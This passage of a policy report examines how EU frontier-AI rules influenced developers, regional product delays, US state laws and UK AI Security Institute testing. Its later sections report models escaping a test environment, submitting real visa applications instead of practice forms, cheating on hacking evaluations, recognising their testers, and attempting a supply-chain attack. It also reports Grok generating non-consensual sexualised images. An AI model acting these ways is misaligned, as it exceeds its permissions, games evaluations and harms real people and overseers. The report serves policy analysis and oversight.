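| OpenAI's notice of the Hugging Face break-in | Information | EU reporting duty |
| OpenAI's six-monthly decisions on updating model reports | Information | EU Code |
| Oversight by the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary | Regional, but without a change to the product | EU Code |
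| Manipulation in OpenAI's new framework | Global, on paper | EU Code |
| Google's manipulation threshold and governance section | Global, on paper | Possibly the EU Code; Google credits its own research for the threshold |
| Google's stricter security standard | Global | Unclear |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Global, on paper | California first, then the EU |
| End of Anthropic's promise to pause | Global, but weaker | Fear of falling behind competitors |

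Google's security standard is the change most likely to affect the daily work of staff, since it includes background checks for people with sensitive access and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. It is also one of the hardest to attribute to the EU rules, because Google has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models.

None of the companies' frameworks or announcements describes a model that a developer retrained, postponed or withheld worldwide because of the Code. This fits the earlier comparison of costs, since a company could lose customers in every market if a safeguard delays a release. A developer might have made such a change without announcing it, in which case the evidence would be in its confidential reports to the AI Office.

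## Products withheld from, delayed in or altered for one region

Several developers have held products back only in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, compares the release dates of 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launched between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7 per cent.

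Those shares come to about 41 and 26 releases, so GovAI's total of 68 cases evidently counts the EU and the UK separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 to regulation, especially data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

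The length of the delays is less well documented. *Consumer waiting game* (Markeviciute, 2025) puts the typical gap at three to five months, and nearly a year in some cases, but it covers technology products in general. Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model available. GovAI reports one such wait, of 71 days in 2024, for the Claude 3 Opus web app from Anthropic, but European developers could use the model through its API from the first day.

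### Which products and which laws

Many of the best-known cases involve an AI feature inside a phone, search engine or messaging app. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* collected several of them in April 2025.

| Date | Product | Region | Delay or change | Reason given | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Italy | Four weeks | Regulator's order | Data protection |
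| 2023–2025 | Meta AI in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | EU | 18 months | European regulation | Mainly data protection |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus web app (Anthropic) | EU | 71 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2024–2025 | AI Overviews in Google Search | EU | Nine months, then only eight member states | European regulation | Unclear |
| 2024–2025 | Apple Intelligence | EU | Until spring 2025 | Regulatory uncertainty | Competition |
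| January 2025 | Sora, a video generator (OpenAI) | EU and UK | Still missing that month | Unclear | Unclear |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | EU | Withheld at release | European regulation | Probably data protection |
| January 2026 | Image generation in Grok (xAI) | Countries where certain images are illegal | Feature blocked | Local law | Online safety and image abuse |
| June 2026 | Siri AI on iPhone and iPad (Apple) | EU | No launch date as of July 2026 | Duty to open the phone to rival assistants | Competition |

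The competition law in the table is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their features to rivals. GovAI's figures do not include Apple, which may be why this law hardly appears in them.

Companies have blamed different laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found that Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, Meta the GDPR and OpenAI the AI Act. OpenAI's explanation is the hardest to assess, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

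### How companies confine a change to one region

The simplest way to withhold a product from a country is to block visitors whose internet addresses are located there. Users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Italians did this within days when OpenAI cut them off in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. On the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as before to publish a new version of their software, but their release rate then recovered.

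Italian web searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day. Over the week, about 9 per cent more Italians used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers lost time finding a way around the block. Their paper describes the loss as a halving of output, which is too strong because their broader measures of activity showed no clear change. *Beyond Code* (2025) later estimated an immediate 8.7 per cent fall in productivity, and notes that VPN use may hide part of the effect.

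The block also covered only one product. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy throughout (*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024). European developers likewise got access to Claude 3 Opus before the public did. A company can therefore keep an app out of a country and still sell the underlying model there.

A company that controls the device can withhold a product from some devices in a region but not others. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that Europeans would get its new assistant on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, iPads or the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. App developers in the EU cannot test the new features on the excluded devices.

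Meta lets people download its models, so it cannot check where each user is and has relied on its licence to restrict use by region. The Llama 4 licence grants people who live in the EU, and companies based there, no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans may still use products that others build on those models. The licence does not stop anyone from copying the files, but it probably deters established companies from building products on a model they have no right to use.

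To get ChatGPT back into Italy, OpenAI kept the same product and added a notice, a form and an age check for Italian or European users.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended access from Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models and did not check users' ages.

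Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* sets out the terms the Italian regulator gave OpenAI on 12 April. OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data and to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. Users in Italy would have to declare that they were adults. The Garante set later deadlines for a plan to verify users' ages and for an information campaign in the Italian media.

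OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Its changes varied in reach:

| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Age check at sign-up | Italy |
| "Welcome back" page with links to privacy information | Italy |
| Form to object to the use of personal data for training | EU or Europe |
| More information about data use | Europe and, in some cases, elsewhere |
| Switch to turn off chat history and keep those chats out of training | Worldwide |

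The first four come from accounts of OpenAI's talks with the regulator. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the welcome page and the form, and ThePrint reports that people who wanted to object had to supply prompts showing that ChatGPT had processed their data. The phrase "in some cases, also non-European users" comes from the Garante's statement, quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

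The switch matters most for foreign influence because Americans got it too. OpenAI announced it in *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* on 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy. The announcement does not mention Italy and presents the switch as an easier version of an existing opt-out. OpenAI may have been planning it anyway, but the Garante had demanded a right to object to training two weeks before the announcement, so Italy probably at least sped up the release.

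The fine that followed had much less effect. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million, partly for failing to run the information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the order on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine*. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator in that country. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its base in February 2024, so the court held that Italy had to hand over the case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that this was Europe's only GDPR fine over generative AI, which leaves none in force.

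Italy got changes within a month by cutting off access, but its fine took another year and a half and achieved nothing. Italy could act so quickly because OpenAI had no base in the EU in March 2023, so any national regulator could intervene. Ireland's regulator now takes the lead, which would make it harder for a single country to do the same under data protection law.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

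In January 2026, several governments put pressure on xAI over its chatbot Grok, which is part of Elon Musk's social network X. People were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without consent. Indonesia blocked it on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia did so the same weekend. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026).

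Two days later Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X, which could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* sets out the grounds. The EU was also looking into possible violations, France and India issued warnings, and the Philippines prepared a block. On 14 January California began its own investigation, and late that day X announced new limits (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

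In a statement quoted by DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This restriction applied to all users, so on paper it was worldwide. But X blocked the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

Neither measure worked well at first. The next morning, Associated Press reporters could still edit images with a free account, through a separate button on X and on Grok's website and app. The tool also made pictures of people in bikinis for an account in California. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) mentions reports that Grok still produced images of real people in swimwear in the UK, France and Belgium.

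Nine reporters tested Grok again after the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (February 2026). Grok sometimes complied with requests for sexualized images even when they told it that the person in the picture had not consented. The improvement was clearest on Grok's public X account, which, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, no longer produced the same flood of images.

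British law has a similar gap: the regulator, Ofcom, could demand much more of the social network X than of xAI, the company that built the Grok model. Ofcom said the Online Safety Act limited its power to investigate images that a standalone chatbot creates, so its case covered X and not xAI (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026)). On 14 October 2026 it narrowed the case further, to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

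Foreign governments were partly responsible for the worldwide editing ban. Before they acted, press enquiries about the images had received only the reply "legacy media lies", and the limits came within five days of the first block. But California's investigation, opened on the day of the announcement, also gave the company a domestic reason to act. The change that applied only in certain territories is easier to attribute, because X tied it to local law.

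### Why companies wait

A company may delay a product because it can do without the market, or because it takes the law seriously enough to wait until it can comply. Taylor Wessing leans towards the second explanation and expects companies to use the time to meet EU requirements. Bill Echikson of the Digital Innovation Initiative told Fortune (2025) that companies were delaying launches because they were unsure about penalties and fines, and that they might also be "making a political point about overregulation".

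GovAI's comparison of the EU and the UK supports the view that companies are reacting to the law. Products are delayed less often in the UK than in the EU, even though the UK is the smaller market and should see more delays if companies were putting off launches where they expected too little business. The two have similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the difference to the EU enforcing its law more aggressively and being slow to explain how it applies to language models. Language may also explain part of the difference, since an English-language product needs little adaptation for the UK.

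Apple offers its Siri AI assistant to Europeans on the Mac but withholds it on the iPhone, whose operating system, unlike the Mac's, is covered by the relevant duties of the Digital Markets Act. Apple evidently wants European customers for the product but objects to giving competing assistants the same access to messages, files and other apps, which it says would expose users to data theft. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds this argument a little hollow, because outside AI assistants already run on the Mac with few restrictions.

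Apple and the Commission disagree about who is responsible for the delay. Apple says it offered to route rival assistants through an intermediary, which it would introduce over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale. It says the Commission rejected every proposal. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) describes the offer as specific to the EU, so even a settlement might leave iPhones elsewhere unchanged. According to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), the Commission replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption, and that this was "not an option".

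Withholding a product can also pressure the regulator, because customers may blame the government. Three weeks after Apple's announcement, its chief executive, Tim Cook, held talks with Henna Virkkunen that both sides could present as progress. The launch remained blocked, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) notes that the EU is already considering looser data protection rules for AI development. In the same article, John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, says that policymakers should take delays into account when they design such rules.

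There is some evidence that companies can do without the European market for certain products. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. It gives many of its models away, so it loses little direct revenue when Europeans cannot download one. GovAI found that delays have generally become rarer. It suggests this is because companies now have more to gain from selling widely and have better staff for handling regulation. Clearer guidance from regulators may also have helped.

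No frontier developer has left the EU market altogether. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all published EU training-data summaries for some of their models, which they would have little reason to do if they were leaving. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies in GovAI's data delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK because of European rules, though US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw one. The data end before AI Act enforcement began, so they cannot show whether the prospect of fines has made companies more cautious.

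## Whether other legislatures copied the EU rules

The EU's influence over US developers depends on their European customers, but a California law binds them wherever they sell. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought California was the most plausible route for EU rules to enter American law. The GDPR had already inspired California's 2018 privacy law, as well as Brazil's data protection law, according to Crum.

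Two laws may resemble each other because both drew on the same earlier source, so resemblance alone does not prove that one legislature copied the other. Copying is more likely if the sponsors say they followed the EU, or if successive drafts moved closer to the EU text once it was public. The best evidence would be a distinctive feature in a bill, such as a threshold or definition, that nobody had used before the EU did.

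### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk (ZwillGen, 2025). They must also publish a report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

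*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this checking is weak because enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents and examine models.

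The law's drafting history suggests that it came mostly from California's own politics. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. It would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power and required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice.

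The group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It mentions the AI Act in a survey of what other governments had done, but takes its main historical lessons from the internet, consumer products and energy policy. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

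Wiener's July 2025 amendments also required developers to hire outside evaluators, as did the final Code, published the same month. SB 1047 had called for audits a year earlier, so the timing is weak evidence of copying. The legislature removed the requirement from Wiener's 2025 bill before passing it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

The numbers in the law are not distinctively European either. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of that. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, which is also the longest deadline in the Code. But US drug regulators have long given manufacturers 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects, and the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. The California report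 has a chapter on "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, so both sets of drafters could have borrowed the deadline from medical regulation.

Governor Newsom called California's SB 53 "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies" beyond the state's borders (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). Haley Fine, a privacy lawyer, sees a European precedent for the law. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, she writes that California has "once again followed suit", as it did after the GDPR, but she also argues that SB 53 and the EU AI Act have little in common.

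The Hugging Face break-in supports her second point. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, whereas the Code also counts a serious cybersecurity breach.

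California then turned to older law when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, arguing that the company is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. Bonta is already seeking more than the AI Office, which has so far only asked questions.

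### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, moved away from the EU model as lawmakers revised it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk. The Code has a similar rule but lets the company set the criteria. An early draft of the act also required outside audits. The final law omits both the release ban and the audit requirement.

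Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Technology companies had pressed her hard, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders then strengthened somewhat. The resulting text largely follows California's wording.

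Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules could bring New York's requirements closer to the EU's or move them further away.

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
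|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Safety framework | In full to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
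| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American laws make more of the framework itself public, and New York's usual deadline is shorter than most of the Code's. The EU has stricter evaluation rules and much larger fines. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the maximum EU fine would be about 138 times California's maximum for one violation.

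EU law also covers more models and more kinds of harm. Epoch AI estimates from May 2026, cited by CSIS, put three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number above California's threshold is probably higher, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. None of the three is Anthropic's, yet Anthropic published a plan for complying with SB 53. Both state laws concentrate on catastrophes, while the Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

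Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to the Code in one respect, because it requires independent evaluation of frontier developers. It can also penalise the evaluators, which EU law does not do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as the third such state law enacted, after those of California and New York. But the California report notes that Illinois lawmakers were already considering yearly outside audits in June 2025, a month before the final Code. Earlier drafts of the Code had also included outside assessment, so the dates do not show who influenced whom.

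Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring both the New York and Illinois frameworks. CSIS likewise suspects a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards California's text once it became law. The de jure effect therefore came from California's rules rather than the EU's.

### South Korea, Japan, Brazil and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, shows more signs of European influence. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its rules for "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, resemble the EU's rules for "high-risk" systems. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and report the results to the government.

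Korea applies these safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, if other criteria are also met. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would barely affect a frontier developer, so the law's influence will depend more on whether companies want good relations with Seoul.

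Foreign companies must also name a representative in Korea if they have more than 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. This resembles the AI Act's rule on authorised representatives, but Korea has had a similar rule for foreign internet companies since 2019, with nearly identical thresholds. That rule came a year after the GDPR introduced its own. The EU may therefore have influenced the Korean act through its earlier privacy law.

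Japan chose a lighter approach than the EU. Its AI promotion law of May 2025 has no computing threshold and no fines. Companies are expected to try to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance. The government wanted to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and worried that Japan was adopting it too slowly. Ministers thought existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with most harms.

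Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 is the closest to the EU's approach. It bans some uses, puts heavier duties on high-risk systems and has separate rules for general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", a term the AI Act had already applied to such models. It has no computing threshold, so a regulator would have to decide which developers it covers. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but the Senate's vote alone does not bind any developer.

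Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and the government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose ones. The government presented the bill as compatible with the EU's approach. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, prioritized AI adoption and economic growth.

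The Canadian bill also shows that matching numbers don't prove copying. Its maximum fine for breaking the main duties was 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or C$10 million if that was higher. The AI Act has the same percentage for general-purpose models, but Canada proposed its figure before the EU had written any rules for those models.

### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

Several federal proposals from 2026 contain duties much like the EU's. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The six sponsors quoted in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) mention American innovation, catastrophic risk and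 a model that had just escaped its test environment, but none of them mentions the EU.

A Senate draft in September went further, proposing a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, but only in the EU market. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

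The White House has meanwhile moved towards incident reporting, again after a problem in the United States. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website instead of filling in a practice form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the administration's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process, and federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

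The Constitution may also limit how much of the EU rules Congress could copy. In *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a master's thesis from Vienna, Gmeiner (2026) argues that key duties in the AI Act would face serious First Amendment obstacles if Congress enacted them. US law gives governments much less room than EU law does to balance free expression against other rights. The obstacle is probably greatest for a duty to prevent manipulation, which concerns the content of a model's output, and smaller for a duty to report a break-in. A company can still choose to follow EU rules worldwide, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

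Many of the federal proposals would also override, or pre-empt, state laws. CSIS traces the effort to 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states whose AI laws were "onerous". An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, from June 2026, would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

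The FRONTIER Act narrowed this to a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the change in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding federal rules that would leave states free to go further. Anthropic circulated its own bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears it could prevent stricter rules later.

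At present, a developer that publishes a safety framework is meeting both California and EU requirements. If Congress pre-empted the California requirement without replacing it, the developer would have one less reason to keep publishing, and it would be much easier to see how much the EU rule achieves alone.

### Common sources

CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains the similarities between American and European rules. It argues that the rules developed together between 2023 and 2025, because many of the same people worked on them. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the Code. He and Markus Anderljung, who also helped draft the Code, reviewed a draft of the California report. Mostly the same companies and campaign groups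 lobbied in each place, and some of the groups shared funders.

CSIS has a reason to play down the EU's role, since it wants Washington to accept these measures and warns against seeing them as imports. But Laura Caroli, one of the two authors, advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she has no obvious reason to deny the EU credit. The dates and drafts mostly support their account. Shared advisers do not rule out European influence, though, because an expert who had spent months arguing over the Code could bring its ideas to California without leaving any trace in the text of a bill.

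The EU was also influenced from abroad. CSIS notes that Biden's computing threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were drafting rules for frontier models at about the same time. The AI Act required the AI Office to take account of international approaches when organising the Code, and allowed it to invite developers to take part.

The companies' clearest contribution is the safety framework. The capability tiers that the Code requires resemble those in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no similar tiers. Two months after the final Code, California required large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The EU and California could both have taken the idea from the companies, or from the promises the companies made in Seoul.

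The parts of the EU rules that did not come from the companies are a better test of copying. They include the lower threshold, the risk of manipulation, fines based on turnover and the Commission's power to designate smaller models. California considered a power similar to the Commission's, letting its attorney general propose ways to deal with risks from smaller developers, but dropped it. None of the four is in SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. Brazil's Senate borrowed the EU's category of systemic risk, but Brazil has no authority over how a company in San Francisco trains its models.

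## Model testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests new American models before release. The practice goes back to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading companies agreed that governments should test models before release. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, reported in early 2024 that it had started this testing.

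In 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* cited Politico's finding that three of the four major developers had not yet given the institute the promised access to their latest models. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested two models before release, first Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1.

### How a test runs

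The AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one that July. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards.

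AISI cannot test everything, so it concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that AISI can identify such models in advance by the amount of computation used to train them, but acknowledges that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. EU and California laws similarly use training computation to identify models.

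The depth of access varies. Testers can learn a lot through the programming interface that customers use, but they need to know how safeguards work to test them thoroughly. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025), the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to the system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, the institute's testers saw the design of the system that monitors conversations, the company's policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models.

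Most of the tests fall into four areas. AISI checks how much a model could help someone attack computer systems or make chemical or biological weapons, and whether it can carry out long tasks on its own in ways that limit human oversight. It tries to get around the model's safeguards. It also studies effects on society, such as how well a model can change people's beliefs. More recently, AISI has added tests of the model's own conduct, such as whether it would sabotage AI safety research.

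The cheapest method is a set of questions. A second AI model grades the answers using a guide written by experts, and AISI checks its grades against those of human experts. To test hacking skills, AISI hides a piece of text in a target computer system and sees whether the model can find it, or sets up a larger simulation that requires a series of steps. Human specialists also work through a scenario with the model or pursue an open-ended goal with it, such as making a lot of money. The slowest method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the AI and with existing tools such as a search engine.

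AISI combines these methods in three tiers, which in 2024 it described as an ideal it was still working towards:

| Tier | When AISI uses it | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | First, to spot possible problems quickly | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | If the light tests suggest a jump in a dangerous ability | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
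| Elevated | If the jump is large or the standard results are worrying | Full expert testing, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

The tiers save time, but AISI does not know how often a light test misses something a deeper one would catch. The EU's Code describes at least 20 business days as necessary for evaluating most systemic risks, and only the elevated tier would clearly give testers that long.

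AISI tells the developer what it finds, including any specific attacks that worked, so the company can improve its safeguards. The company decides whether to release the model. AISI said in its February 2024 description of its approach that it gives feedback on a best-effort basis and is not responsible for release decisions. It also does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science not developed enough to do so.

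Only some of AISI's findings are made public. In May 2024 it published results for several models without naming them, but by 2026 it was publishing evaluations of named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Developers also summarise some of AISI's findings in their system cards. Developers can be sensitive about what outsiders publish. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in another evaluator's report, according to the transcript he published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI has an obvious reason to be tactful in its own reports, because it needs developers' consent for further testing.

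### How much a result proves

People with more time, money or skill than the testers might get a model to do more than it did in a test. AISI tries to anticipate this by giving the model extra tools, training it further on a task or getting past its safeguards. It uses separate tasks for this preparation and for the final test, because reusing the same tasks could make the score too high. Even so, AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the limit of what a determined attacker could achieve.

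AISI's later work supports that caution. In 2026 it reported that AI agents' measured abilities changed when it let them use more computation. It also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In another experiment, an agent confined to AISI's research platform worked out which organisation was running it, despite AISI's countermeasures. A model that can recognise its testers could behave differently for them. So a good result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out a dangerous ability, whereas a bad result proves that the model has one.

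Testing can also cause harm, as it did in 2026 when AISI's own AI agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. It published its findings and tightened its security, though it said in October that some of the work was unfinished. The EU was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the same kind of failure at the time.

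### Why companies want the test

Developers have their own safety teams and can hire private evaluators, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) has to offer something more. Part of what it offers is expertise. AISI says it has spent thousands of hours building sets of tests that let it examine several families of models at once. Its budget is £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect.

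AISI also has access to government secrets. To judge whether a model would help a terrorist group make a weapon, testers need to know what such groups have tried and where they got stuck. Even a company that hires biologists cannot buy an intelligence service's knowledge of these groups. AISI considers this access one of the main advantages of a state tester. Without that help, a developer could have trouble knowing which of its model's answers are dangerous.

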